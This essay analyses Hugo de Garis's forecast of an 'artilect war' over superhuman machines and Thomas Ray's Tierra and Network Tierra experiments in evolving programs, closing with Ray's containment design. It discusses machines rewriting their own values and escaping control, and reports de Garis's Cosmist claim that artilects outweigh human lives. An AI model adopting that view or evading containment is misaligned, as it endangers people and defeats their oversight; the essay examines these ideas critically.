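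The comparison leaves out that the builders of an artilect would have a good deal of influence over what it cared about, at least at first, whereas mosquitoes had none over what people care about. To explain why the builders' influence would not last, de Garis needs the earlier argument about machines that change themselves.

### Evolution by engineers

De Garis was known for evolving circuits, but his 1990 argument concerned machines that would experiment on themselves after people had built them, not minds that engineers evolve. Engineers' use of evolution enters the argument in his 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War*, which has the same title as the book. There he wrote that a human brain has about a quadrillion connections between its neurons and that engineers would need genetic algorithms to build anything so complex. Opponents of artilects could then argue that evolved machines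 would be potentially dangerous because their behavior would be too complex to predict.

This second argument does not depend on machines modifying themselves, and de Garis's laboratory work gives it some support. His group could not explain its line-motion detector, and the memory unit responded to three pulses as well as to four. These results are small-scale evidence that evolved circuits can surprise their builders. But nothing in the design could experiment on itself, as the artilect he described in 1990 would, so the work provides no evidence that a machine will rewrite its own values.

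A surprising machine is also not necessarily hostile. The memory unit was off by a single pulse, and evolution by engineers has no built-in tendency to produce errors that harm people. Engineers can discard a bad candidate before they connect it to anything, as long as their tests reveal the fault, but they lose that opportunity if the machine changes itself after release.

The two arguments are stronger together. If engineers evolved a mind they did not understand, they might not know whether it would begin to change itself. A rule against building self-modifying machines would not help much if nobody could recognise one. Combining the arguments would also let de Garis explain, without relying on his definition, how an obedient machine could become disobedient.

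### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected people to notice the danger and to disagree violently about it. In 1990 he named two camps. The "Cosmists" would want artilects to evolve freely, a name he chose because he thought advanced artilects would probably leave Earth for the wider cosmos. The "Terras", whom he later called Terrans, would want humans to remain dominant on Earth. As a way out, he suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but some Terrans might reject even that because the artilects could come back.

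Cosmists would argue that human concerns are very small compared with the universe. People live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Cosmists would see the creation of a higher form of being as humanity's destiny, and de Garis thought this belief could serve as a religion for scientists who had no other.

In 2001 de Garis made the case with a story about a visitor from space who arrives on Earth three billion years ago and finds only bacteria. The visitor alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell, which means there will be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven's Ninth. If that would have been a tragedy, de Garis argued, so would preventing whatever artilects might create. We do not wish that larger creatures had never evolved, even though many bacteria later died as their food.

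The story is persuasive because most people have no sympathy for bacteria, which as far as anyone knows want nothing and fear nothing. People, however, want to go on living. To outweigh the loss of their lives, de Garis wrote that a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, but he did not explain where the number came from. The story also gives no reason to hurry, or to accept human extinction in exchange for artilects. Someone could agree that a world with artilects would be better than one without them and still insist on waiting until people could build them safely.

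De Garis's other Cosmist arguments, if right, show that people will build artilects but not that they should. He argues that people are curious by nature, that the artificial brain industry will become too large to stop, and that defence ministries will not let a rival get ahead.

Terrans would reply that the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build an artilect. De Garis also attributed to them the complaint that Cosmists would be gambling with everyone else's lives as well as their own. This complaint about fairness may be their best argument. They can make it without proving that artilects would probably be hostile, because even a fairly small risk of extinction is a lot to impose on people who have not agreed to it. De Garis added that Terrans would feel horror at the thought of their children becoming something utterly alien.

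The third camp, the Cyborgs, appears in the 2008 paper. They would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some would argue that this avoids the conflict, since people would no longer face a superior species if everyone joined it. De Garis had already called the idea naive in 2001, because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He imagined a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The computer would have trillions of times the brain's capacity, so only about a trillionth of the child's thinking would still be human. Terrans would think she had killed her baby. They would also find it hard to tell Cyborgs from people by sight, which would make them more suspicious of everyone.

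This is a good objection to the claim that conversion would prevent conflict. It is less convincing as a prediction that Terrans would hate every Cyborg, because it relies on a sudden and enormous change. People might react differently to small additions over several generations.

### The first strike

A September 1999 mailing-list post, *Artilects & stuff*, quotes de Garis as saying that a war over artilects, killing billions of people, would be "almost inevitable" before the end of the twenty-first century. In the 2008 paper he described how it would come about. As robots became more intelligent every year, public alarm would grow and political parties would form around the question. Opponents would then begin to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories.

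In the final step of de Garis's argument, the Terrans would have to attack before artilects or advanced Cyborgs existed. They could defeat the Cosmists, who are only human, but not these beings. The Cosmists could follow the same reasoning and would arm themselves in advance. De Garis expected the Terrans to seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, and the Cosmists to strike back at once.

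He supposed that Terrans would accept the deaths of a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. They might if they simply counted lives, since with about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extermination amounts to 8 million expected deaths. But de Garis also predicted that the Cosmists would be ready and that the war would kill billions. If it killed 4 billion, counting lives would justify a strike only if the Terrans thought extermination more likely than not and were sure that the war would prevent it. A Terran who also counted future generations might accept a war at a lower risk of extermination. Others would see that the war would probably kill many of the people it was meant to save.

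De Garis noticed this himself. He wrote in 2001 that humanity would go to war to avoid annihilation and would kill itself off "or almost" in the process. He treated this as the tragedy of the situation and did not consider that it might stop the Terrans from attacking. The nuclear powers, which he had used as his comparison in 1990, have also had reasons to fear a first strike, and so far the expected destruction has helped to deter them from attacking. That is some evidence against his prediction, but it is not decisive, because a Terran who believed that the Cosmists were about to gain a permanent advantage would have a reason to attack quickly that is absent from most nuclear crises.

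In 1990 de Garis hoped that the danger would persuade people to set up a "skeleton world government". He discussed a ban or moratorium on artilects, but doubted that a world state strong enough to enforce one would exist within 20 to 50 years. By 2008 he expected a global government by the middle of the century, but he saw it as something for the Terrans to capture. A government that powerful could inspect laboratories and close factories without exterminating anybody. It would also weaken one of his main reasons for expecting artilects, since states under a common government would have less need to compete by building smarter soldiers.

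### The numbers for machine intelligence

De Garis often described artilects as trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He reached this figure by comparing rates of bit operations, or how many times per second a system can process a zero or a one.

| System | Operations a second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ neurons, with 10⁴ connections each, at 10 bits a second per connection |
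| Hand-held artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit and switching 10¹⁵ times a second |
| Artilect the size of an asteroid | 10⁵² | The same technology on a far larger scale |

De Garis's multiplication for the brain is correct, but his figure for the hand-held machine is ten times too high, because 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ is 10³⁹. He made a larger error in an earlier article, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001). There he gave an asteroid a trillion trillion trillion atoms, or 10³⁶, which at the same switching speed would make 10⁵¹ operations a second, but he wrote 10⁵⁵. He also described such an asteroid as hundreds of kilometres across, but a rock with 10³⁶ atoms would be about 200 metres across.

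None of this affects the comparison much, because even 10³⁹ is 10²³ times his figure for the brain. His assumptions about hardware matter more, because his totals describe what hypothetical hardware might do. De Garis expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, but commercial memory chips still need far more than one atom per bit. He also knew that ordinary computing at that density would produce so much heat that the circuits would explode, so he assumed engineers would develop "reversible" computing, which keeps all its information and in principle need not produce that heat.

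The larger gap is between operations and intelligence, and de Garis partly admitted it. In the 2001 article he wrote that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he thought them necessary for it. In 2008 he added that the best supercomputers were already close to his estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁶ operations a second, but were still far from intelligent by human standards. He thought they lacked knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits, and he expected molecule-sized robots to provide it by exploring the brain from inside.

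His laboratory had met the same problem on a smaller scale when the CAM-Brain Machine's speed did not help people work out how to connect its modules. Yet in the 2008 paper de Garis said he would prove that artilects would have "mental capacities" trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He calculated switching speed, and he had no unit for measuring how many times more intelligent one mind is than another.

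A machine would need only a modest advantage over people to outwit them, so the danger does not depend on these numbers. But de Garis relies on an enormous gap when he compares people to mosquitoes and when he values one artilect above a trillion trillion human lives.

### The "gigadeath" forecast

De Garis expected the war to kill billions of people, a toll he called "gigadeath". He based this estimate on a chart of deaths in major wars, with 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He then extended the line to the late twenty-first century.

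It does if the line curves upwards steeply enough. The Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815 and the Second World War in 1945, so his figures rise by a factor of 50 to 100 in 130 years. The same growth over the next 130 years gives, for 2075:

- low estimate: 50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion
- high estimate: 100 million × 100 = 10 billion

A straight line instead adds another 49 to 99 million deaths over those 130 years, for a total of roughly 100 to 200 million in 2075. De Garis's figures rise more steeply towards the end, which fits the curve better, but three wars are far too few to establish either pattern. The curve's high estimate is also more than the number of people now alive, so growth of this kind could not continue for long.

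The curve does poorly on wars that de Garis left off the chart. Extended backwards, it gives fewer than 10,000 deaths for 1648, when the Thirty Years' War ended, but historians count that war's dead in millions. It gives about 4 to 6 million for 1864, when the Taiping civil war in China ended, but common estimates for that war are 20 million or more. The curve would put a major war today at between 600 million and 1.8 billion deaths, but no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll. De Garis was predicting how large major wars would be, not how often they would happen, so the long gap does not refute him, but it left him with no newer war to check his curve against.

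His choice of wars creates a further problem. Wars differ enormously in size, and a few very large ones account for many of the deaths. The record death toll can only rise over time, even if the risk of a large war never changes, just as a river's record flood level can only rise as measurements continue. A list of successively larger wars therefore can't show by itself that wars are becoming deadlier. To show that, de Garis would have needed to compare all the wars of each period, including the small ones, and test whether their sizes had changed more than chance would explain.

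He also cited a total for everyone killed for political reasons in the twentieth century, about 200 million in the 2001 article and about 300 million in 2008. He described this total as including purges and genocides, so it measures something different from the deaths on the chart.

A war that killed billions is still quite possible. De Garis mentioned in 1990 that a large nuclear war could kill that many, and weapons may well become more destructive. This argument is based on what weapons can do and doesn't require a chart, but it is no reason to expect that people would fight such a war over artilects.

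### The audience votes

After his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. This alarmed him because he thought such an even division would make the conflict more bitter.

The votes suggest that the Cosmist position appeals to more people than one might expect, but they are otherwise weak evidence. The voters had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard de Garis describe the machines as godlike. He did not say how many people voted or how the results varied between countries. The question gave no probability for the risk, so some listeners may have imagined a remote possibility and others a likely outcome. Voters could answer only yes or no, and could not choose a delay or a limit on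 how intelligent the machines could become.

An even split also does not mean that people are ready to fight, since voters divide nearly in half over many political questions without going to war. De Garis noticed that most people, like him, were "highly ambivalent", awed by artilects and horrified by the possible war. People this ambivalent seem unlikely to exterminate those who vote the other way. To find out, de Garis would have had to ask how strongly they felt and what they would be willing to do about it.

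### Why de Garis kept building

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides and declined to choose between them. His friends called this hypocritical because he expected everybody else to decide, so he chose one. His later statements still vary with the occasion.

An old version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* quotes him from the *New York Times Magazine* of 1 August 1999: "Humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution." It also cites an account of a debate in Zurich on 22 March 2000 that presents him as the Cosmist and the British robotics researcher Kevin Warwick as the Terran. In the February 2001 article, however, he said of the two positions, "I'm both". In the book manuscript of the same year he wrote "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", and explained that he was a Cosmist in private but a Terran in public because he was trying to raise the alarm.

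In 2001 de Garis consistently said that a world without artilects would be a greater loss than a world without people, a view he admitted "sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms", but he also thought that humanity had a right to decide against him. He wrote that a complete Cosmist would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain, and the thought of being the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that living with the consequences had taught him something of what genocide means.

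He gave two main reasons for continuing. One was the "religious awe" he felt at the prospect of helping to create something godlike. The other was practical. He thought that machines close to human intelligence were still decades away, and that for the next 30 to 40 years artificial brains would clean houses, teach children, help experts and free people from dull and dangerous work. He therefore considered it premature to stop in 2001, but thought humanity should have the debate early and be ready to decide once the machines began to get really intelligent.

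De Garis's practical argument conflicts with his own forecast. He predicted that artificial brains would become the world's largest industry and that its economic and military momentum would make it extremely hard to stop. If so, each decade of building makes a later decision to stop less realistic. He wanted humanity to have a choice, but his plan postponed that choice until, by his own account, it would probably be too late. He could reply that nobody will take the question seriously or support a ban until progress produces machines clever enough to frighten them. That may be true, but it suggests that people will fail to stop in time, and it is not much of a reason to keep building.

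A profile titled *Hugo de Garis*, on the website of his later collaborator Ben Goertzel, calls him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". It compares him with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, two technologists who had also warned about new technology. De Garis was building the technology that he said might destroy the world, while their work was only indirectly related to the dangers they described.

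The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), a summary of a 90-minute interview, reports that de Garis "remains torn" between the grandeur of superhuman minds and the danger they pose. Current AI systems impress him, and he treats them almost as intellectual companions. He still doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that repeatedly improve themselves.

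## Thomas Ray's project to let programs evolve across the internet

Ray needed only one program that could copy itself and left the rest to evolution, whereas de Garis's engineers needed a fitness function for every module. Ray had come across self-copying programs in Core Wars, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory, and he added mutation. He built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") at the University of Delaware and published his first results in 1991.

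Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software. Ray chose this partly for safety, but it also let him design a language in which programs could evolve. In an ordinary machine language, almost any random change breaks a program. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes two features that made programs in Ray's language less likely to break. First, the language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. The Core Wars language seems to have about ten, but they include numbers, and counting every combination gives around 10¹¹. Second, Tierra uses patterns instead of numerical addresses. A jump comes with a short pattern of zeros and ones, such as 0001, and the machine goes to the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1110. The jump can still work after a mutation has moved the code around it.

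Ray wrote the first program, the "ancestor", by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except reproduce. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory of that size. It then copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and the copy starts running on its own virtual processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

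A run began with one ancestor in a memory of about 60,000 instructions. After some 400,000 steps there were about 375 programs and the memory was 80 per cent full. A routine called the "reaper" then began making room by deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. The remaining programs took turns on the real processor. Tierra also flipped bits at random, most often during copying. It flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 new copies of the ancestor contained a copying error.

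### The parasites

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the program finds an "end" where its copying code begins. It then measures itself at 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those.

The resulting 45-instruction program is a parasite. It has no copying code, so it cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets any program run its neighbours' code, although it stops programs from writing over one another. When the parasite calls for copying code, the machine finds the nearest match in an 80-instruction neighbour, whose code then copies the parasite.

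Other forms followed over about a billion steps.

| Length | How the program reproduces |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor copies itself without help |
| 45 | A parasite uses a neighbour's copying code |
| 79 | A host copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A parasite gets past that resistance |
| 80 | A "hyper-parasite" takes over a parasite's processor, which then copies the hyper-parasite |
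| 61 | A "social" program reproduces only next to similar programs |
| 27 | A "cheater" sits between social programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the next |

Ray tested some of these relationships by putting programs together in an otherwise empty memory. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor but soon died out when placed between two resistant hosts. Of 15 parasites with 51 instructions, only one could live with the resistant host. These tests are better evidence of resistance than a count of which programs happened to be common during a long run.

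Ray had not planned any of these relationships, but his design made the first, parasitism, easy to evolve. Two of the ancestor's patterns differed by a single digit, so one mutation could produce a parasite, which could survive because Tierra let it run its neighbours' code.

Evolution also made copying faster. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of only 3.6, so its copying code must also have become more efficient. At the end of another, much longer run, Ray found one way this can happen. The ancestor performs four useful steps and two overhead steps for every instruction it copies. A descendant performed the useful steps three times in each pass through its copying loop, so it copied three instructions in 14 steps instead of 18. Programmers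 call this "unrolling the loop".

### Why complexity stalled

Many of these programs succeeded by doing the same job with less code. If copying time is proportional to length and every program gets equal processor time, a 20-instruction program doubles four times in the time an 80-instruction program doubles once, so one of each becomes 16 short programs and 2 long ones. The longer program's extra 60 instructions would have to be extremely useful to make up for this. Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, called this pressure toward short programs a primary obstacle to complexity and wrote that in Tierra there was "no need to do anything more complicated than copy yourself quickly".

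Ray could remove this handicap by giving programs processor time in proportion to their length, so that both programs in the example double equally often. In his long runs with this rule, typical lengths stayed in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions within another million or two steps and rose no further. When he favoured long programs outright, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. But longer programs are not necessarily more complex, since the extra instructions may do nothing.

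In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray concluded that Tierra's programs had shown only "modest" increases in complexity. A few years later, in *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote that Tierra always entered "permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of rich evolution. The disadvantage of being longer was evidently only part of the problem, because complexity stalled even without it. Apart from the other programs, Tierra's environment was the same everywhere, so there was little that a more complex program could do better.

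### A reserve on the internet

In March 1995, Ray proposed giving the programs a larger and more varied environment, which he called a "biodiversity reserve for digital organisms". He was also campaigning to secure rain forest reserves in Costa Rica, and he wrote a companion proposal for those. Volunteers would run a networked version of Tierra in the background, using only the processor time that their other programs left free. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) hoped for thousands of volunteers. The digital organisms could exchange messages and send their own code from one computer to another.

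Ray thought of processor time as the organisms' energy, and on the internet the supply would be uneven. A computer has little spare processor time while its owner is working and more when the owner is asleep. Organisms on idle machines could reproduce faster, so evolution might favour those that moved around the planet every day to stay on its dark side. But some people work at night or leave their computers idle at noon, so an organism that could sense how much processor time was available would do better than one that followed the clock.

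The best machine would also be a poor choice if every organism went there, because they would have to share its processor. Ray therefore expected evolution to favour organisms that took account of where others were going. He imagined that the organisms' bodies might eventually spread over many computers, with distant parts sending information about local conditions to something like a central nervous system. In *Digital Biodiversity Reserve*, Ray (1997) still expected that the organisms would have to "intelligently navigate the net".

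Ray meant these conditions only to get complexity started. After that, he expected the organisms to increase it by adapting to one another, as they had in Tierra. His example was a tropical rain forest on white sand. The physical surroundings are just sand, air, water and sunlight, but hundreds of thousands of species live there, and most of their adaptations are to other species.

The example shows that living things can be far more complex than the ground they live on. But the forest's species inherited most of their complexity from ancestors that had evolved for billions of years in many different places. Tierra's programs had also adapted to one another, but their evolution had stalled anyway. Ray was therefore relying heavily on the uneven supply of energy to keep evolution from stalling again.

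### The hoped-for Cambrian explosion

Ray modeled his project on the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of large and varied animals in the fossil record. He dated it to about 600 million years ago (biologists now usually say about 540 million). By his account, life began 3.5 billion years ago and remained single-celled until the explosion. Its suddenness gave him hope. If complexity had grown steadily over the whole history of life, he wrote, trying to produce it through evolution would probably be hopeless. He suggested that complexity may have grown by eight orders of magnitude in three million years, but he did not explain how he had measured it.

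Ray was also optimistic because computers are fast and, he thought, a much better medium for intelligence than living tissue. He asked readers to imagine a society of robots who have never seen carbon-based life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, water and a few minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The theorists say yes, but the engineers ask why anyone would bother when silicon is so much better. Ray agreed with the engineers. Evolution had made the human mind out of a "lousy medium for information processing", so he expected it to produce a mind at least as good, and sooner, in a medium designed for the purpose.

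This argument is flawed because a medium that is good for computing isn't necessarily good for evolving. Ordinary machine language is excellent for computing, but as Ray had explained, programs written in it break so easily that they may be unable to evolve much, so he had to design a special language for Tierra. Carbon chemistry may be slow at arithmetic and still be very good at evolving.

The explosion was sudden, but on Ray's dates life took 2.9 billion years to reach it, which also makes it a less encouraging precedent. Ray saw this problem and proposed engineering the right conditions, since otherwise "we might have to wait millions of years". But biologists did not agree on what had set off the original explosion, and they had only one to study.

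Ray's best guess was that cells had to specialise. *Digital-Organic Analogies* (Ray 1998) points out that a large body needs different types of cell as well as a large number of them. A human has trillions of cells, of at least several hundred types, which all carry the same genes but use different ones. The nearest equivalent in a computer is a program with several threads, each of which runs the program's instructions separately. Threads that run different parts of the program resemble different types of cell.

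Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, had already found that natural selection increased the number of threads. The threads shared the work of copying, so programs with more threads reproduced faster. For the network, Ray wanted threads that did different jobs. His first goal was for a program that began with two types of cell to keep both as it evolved, and his second was for the number of types to then increase.

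### Why Ray would not say what the software was for

Ray wanted to let software evolve freely and then look through the results for programs worth domesticating. People often asked him how he would guide evolution to produce useful software, but he thought this was the wrong question. Rice, silk moths, dogs and penicillin mould all came from organisms that had evolved without human guidance. People saw a use for these organisms and then bred them to suit their needs.

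Ray argued that breeders could never have started earlier in evolution. They know how to turn poor wild corn into high-yielding corn, but not how to breed algae into corn. Someone who had seen only algae could not imagine corn, and even someone with a complete description of corn would not know which changes led to it. Ray imagined biologists landing on another planet at the start of its Cambrian explosion, with a list of all the useful organisms on Earth. He thought they probably could not make any of those organisms appear sooner, and that interfering might reduce the variety the planet would otherwise produce.

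This is a good argument against specifying a distant goal, and the history of invention has many similar cases, but it does not make a useful discovery likely. People could use wild plants because plants store food for themselves and their seeds, and people need food too. Organisms in the reserve would evolve to find processor time and copy themselves, which few computer users need a program to do.

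Ray ruled out using the reserve to produce software for accounting or anything else that needs exact calculation. He thought evolution suited "fuzzy" problems such as recognising patterns, where people could judge the result by its behaviour. The owner of a puppy cannot check its neural circuits, but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Yet he doubted that the reserve would produce software for recognising images or speech, or for controlling robots, because its organisms would never encounter the relevant information. The most obvious product was therefore programs that find their way around a network. He also allowed that evolution might produce something nobody had thought of, as his argument about corn implies.

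### The network ancestor

Ray worked on the network version at ATR with a colleague, Joseph Hart. *The Network Ancestor* (Ray, 1998) describes the program they used to start its evolution. Ray first wrote the program in April 1996 and then refined it for a year. Its code takes up 320 bytes, four times as much as the original ancestor. It begins as a single thread and develops into ten "cells". Two are for reproduction and each copy half of the code, while the other eight are for sensing and each read a report on a different computer in the network.

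The sensory cells then compare the computers in pairs, over three rounds, to find the one with the most processor time per organism. For example, a computer that runs 9,000 steps a second for 300 organisms gives each of them 30 steps, while one that runs 4,000 steps for 50 organisms gives each of them 80, so the slower computer is the better choice. Copying takes about 1,030 steps and a full comparison takes about 510, so the program can make two comparisons before its offspring is ready. The winner of the first goes into the second, so the program compares 15 computers in all and sends its offspring to the best of them.

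In the first tests, more than 90 per cent of the travelling programs were lost on the way, even on a local network, and the organisms quickly evolved to stay on their own computers. Ray's team fixed the losses and added a routine called the "Apocalypse", which killed every organism on a computer from time to time, so a line that never sent offspring elsewhere would eventually die out. By the end of 1996 the network included about 140 computers at research institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe.

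An organism that used its sensory cells to pick a good computer should have had a large advantage over one that moved at random. Tierra went to sleep whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse, and any organism that travelled to a sleeping computer died. When Ray surveyed a network of 148 machines for 48 hours, 37 per cent of the readings came from machines that were asleep. The others differed widely in speed.

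### What evolved, and what did not

For more than a year, the organisms kept losing their sensory cells, usually within a day. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes a typical descendant. It had only reproductive cells, but 256 of them, the most the system allowed. Its code had grown to 4,352 bytes, of which it used only 125. The 256 cells copied 17 bytes each and finished in 202 steps, about a fifth of the time the ancestor needed for a much shorter program. The organism then moved to another computer chosen at random.

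This organism was more than 13 times as long as its ancestor and had far more cells, but it did fewer things, which shows why a program's length is a poor guide to its complexity.

At the end of October 1997, the team discovered that programming errors had effectively disabled the sensory system. One error limited every organism to reports on the same few computers, about a tenth of the network. The sensory cells had been taking up time and space while giving the organisms almost no benefit, so the organisms were better off when evolution removed them.

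*Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) reports that once the sensors worked, the organisms now kept both types of cell indefinitely, with between 4 and 32 cells of each. They evolved various ways of choosing where to go. In several cases a gene (a section of the program with its own task) was duplicated, with the reproductive cells using one copy and the sensory cells the other, and the two copies gradually diverged. Ray considered this significant because biologists think that much of the complexity of living things arose in this way.

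Because of the programming errors, Ray had run an accidental experiment. Similar organisms lost their sensors when the sensors were useless and kept them when they worked, which is good evidence that sensing gave a net advantage. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the first successful run used 60 computers inside ATR, while many of the earlier runs had also used slower international connections. It also concerns only the first of Ray's two goals, since he had written both types of cell himself and evolution had kept them.

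The second goal took longer. Ray and Hart's *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (1999) gave a "descriptive natural history" of what had evolved from the ten-celled ancestor. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray reported that the number of cell types had risen from two to three. The original sensory cells had divided their work into at least two tasks, each performed by a separate group of cells. He called this the first indication that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase that had led to the Cambrian explosion.

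Ray's count depends on how one defines a cell type. He treated two threads as the same type if they ran the same set of instructions, but he acknowledged that a difference could be trivial, and that someone had to study what the code did to find out. The code was very hard to read, even with tools the team had written for the purpose. If his analysis is right, evolution had added a division of labour that nobody had designed. That is a real achievement, although it was only one new type and divided up a task that the ancestor could already do. Ray's results had some influence on other researchers. *Evolution of Genetic Organization*, a paper on similar programs, credits the Tierra experiments with being the first to investigate such specialisation in digital organisms.

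### Did evolution keep going?

New programs appeared in these systems all the time, but most of them made no lasting difference. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, proposed a way to measure whether evolution was still achieving anything. Every kind of organism gets a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which that kind exists and drops to zero when it dies out. The sum of the counters is the system's cumulative activity:

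A(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + a₃(t) + …

Suppose three kinds have existed for 10, 6 and 2 steps, so the total is 18. If the oldest dies out and a new kind replaces it, the counters at the next step are 7, 3 and 1, and the total falls to 11. When new kinds merely replace old ones, the total goes up and down around the same level. It keeps rising over the long run only if successful kinds accumulate or last longer and longer.

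Bedau and colleagues applied this measure to two artificial systems and to the fossil record, where they counted families of organisms. Activity rose over time in the fossil record but showed no such trend in either artificial system. They concluded that artificial evolution was "qualitatively different" from natural evolution.

Their finding is weaker evidence about Tierra than it might seem, because it came from two other systems, Evita and Bugs. Evita was similar to Tierra but did not allow parasites, and its programs could improve only by copying themselves faster. That excluded the interactions that had produced most of the novelty in Tierra. In Bugs, simple agents moved around small blocks of food, and the main way to improve was to visit more of a block's nine squares in turn, which clearly limited how far they could improve. The comparison with fossils is also uneven, since a biological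 family survives as long as any of its species does, while in Evita a single mutation creates a new kind.

Even so, people who looked at Tierra itself came to a similar conclusion. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish wrote that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produce a rich diversity of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out".

Ray did not dispute this about the original Tierra, and he had built the network version to overcome it. He suggested that digital evolution might not yet have had enough time and space, or that computers might be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry. The second possibility was a considerable retreat from the story of the robots and the flask. In *Evolution of Complexity* he illustrated it by comparing evolution to an artist who can work in oil paint but not in stone.

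Ray thought digital evolution would be spectacular if its potential came within several orders of magnitude of organic evolution's, but would "lose its luster" if it fell ten orders of magnitude short. He saw no evidence yet for either outcome. The evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, whereas the three billion bases of the human genome could store about six billion bits. He still thought the possibilities were great enough to justify "a serious and sustained effort".

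### How the project ended

The reserve Ray had proposed never opened, as far as the published record shows. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ* on his website, the software was "not ready for distribution yet", though many people with home computers had expressed interest and versions for Macintosh and Windows were to follow within six months. Ray had hoped for thousands of computers, but his team's test networks had about 150 at most, all at institutions that had agreed to take part.

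Network traffic was one obstacle. In February 1997, a complaint about congestion forced the team to return to testing inside ATR for a time. In a full-scale test that August, the organisms overloaded the slower connections and accounted for as much as half of all traffic at some of the better-connected sites. Volunteers with modems could hardly have joined a network with this much traffic. The team concluded that the normal level of activity was too high and planned to limit the organisms' movement between sites.

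In 1995 Ray warned that people would need patience and asked volunteers for a long-term commitment. He thought a few years would probably be enough to get a sense of the possibilities. Around 2000 he still described the work as ongoing, although by then he also had a post at the University of Oklahoma. Joseph F. Hart's bibliography lists his papers on the experiments from 1998 and 2000. ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001, and the project seems to have ended around then.

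## Ray's view: evolving programs can be contained and domesticated

Ray's first plan for evolving programs was much riskier than the one he carried out. In October 1989 he took it to the artificial life group at Los Alamos, which included Langton and Farmer. According to the journalist Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), self-copying programs would compete for the memory of an isolated personal computer. Ray would label the computer "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port.

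These barriers could not rule out carelessness or sabotage. If someone moved a copy to one of the University of Delaware's shared computers, it might spread from there to the international networks. In November 1988, almost exactly a year before Ray's visit, a student at Cornell University had released the Internet Worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Unlike the worm, Ray's programs would evolve, and Levy points out that natural selection would favour the ones that people found hardest to remove, much as spraying with DDT favours resistant insects.

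Langton and Farmer suggested that Ray simulate an imaginary computer inside a real one and write his programs in a language that only the imaginary computer could run. A stolen copy would then be useless anywhere else. Ray accepted the idea and wrote in an early paper on Tierra that his organisms "can not escape" because they run only on a virtual computer.

### The barriers around the organisms

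Unlike a single virtual machine, the network version had to communicate with other computers. In his proposal of March 1995, Ray therefore explained how he would confine organisms that moved between computers all over the world.

Ray began with the language the organisms are written in. To a real processor, an organism is only a row of numbers in memory. The simulator (the program that creates the virtual machine) reads each number, looks up the matching instruction and carries it out on the virtual machine, so an organism does nothing without the simulator. Ray thought an organism was no more likely to run directly on a real computer than the figures in a spreadsheet are to start copying themselves.

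The simulator itself does not evolve. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, it is an ordinary C program that a volunteer has to download and install. It doesn't copy itself, mutate or travel. It gives the organisms one block of the computer's memory, and they cannot read the rest of the memory or the disk.

Organisms also have no direct access to the network. An instruction to move is only a request to the simulator, which sends the organism's code to a Tierra installation on another computer. The channels it uses connect only participating computers.

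An organism can still request any address, including one that a mutation has scrambled. The simulator replaces that address with the participant's address that differs from it in the fewest bits, so the organism always goes to a computer whose owner has installed Tierra. Internet addresses then had 32 bits, but eight are enough to show the method. If the participants are 00001111, 10101010 and 11110000, and an organism requests 11100001, the requested address differs from theirs in six, four and two bits respectively, so the organism goes to 11110000.

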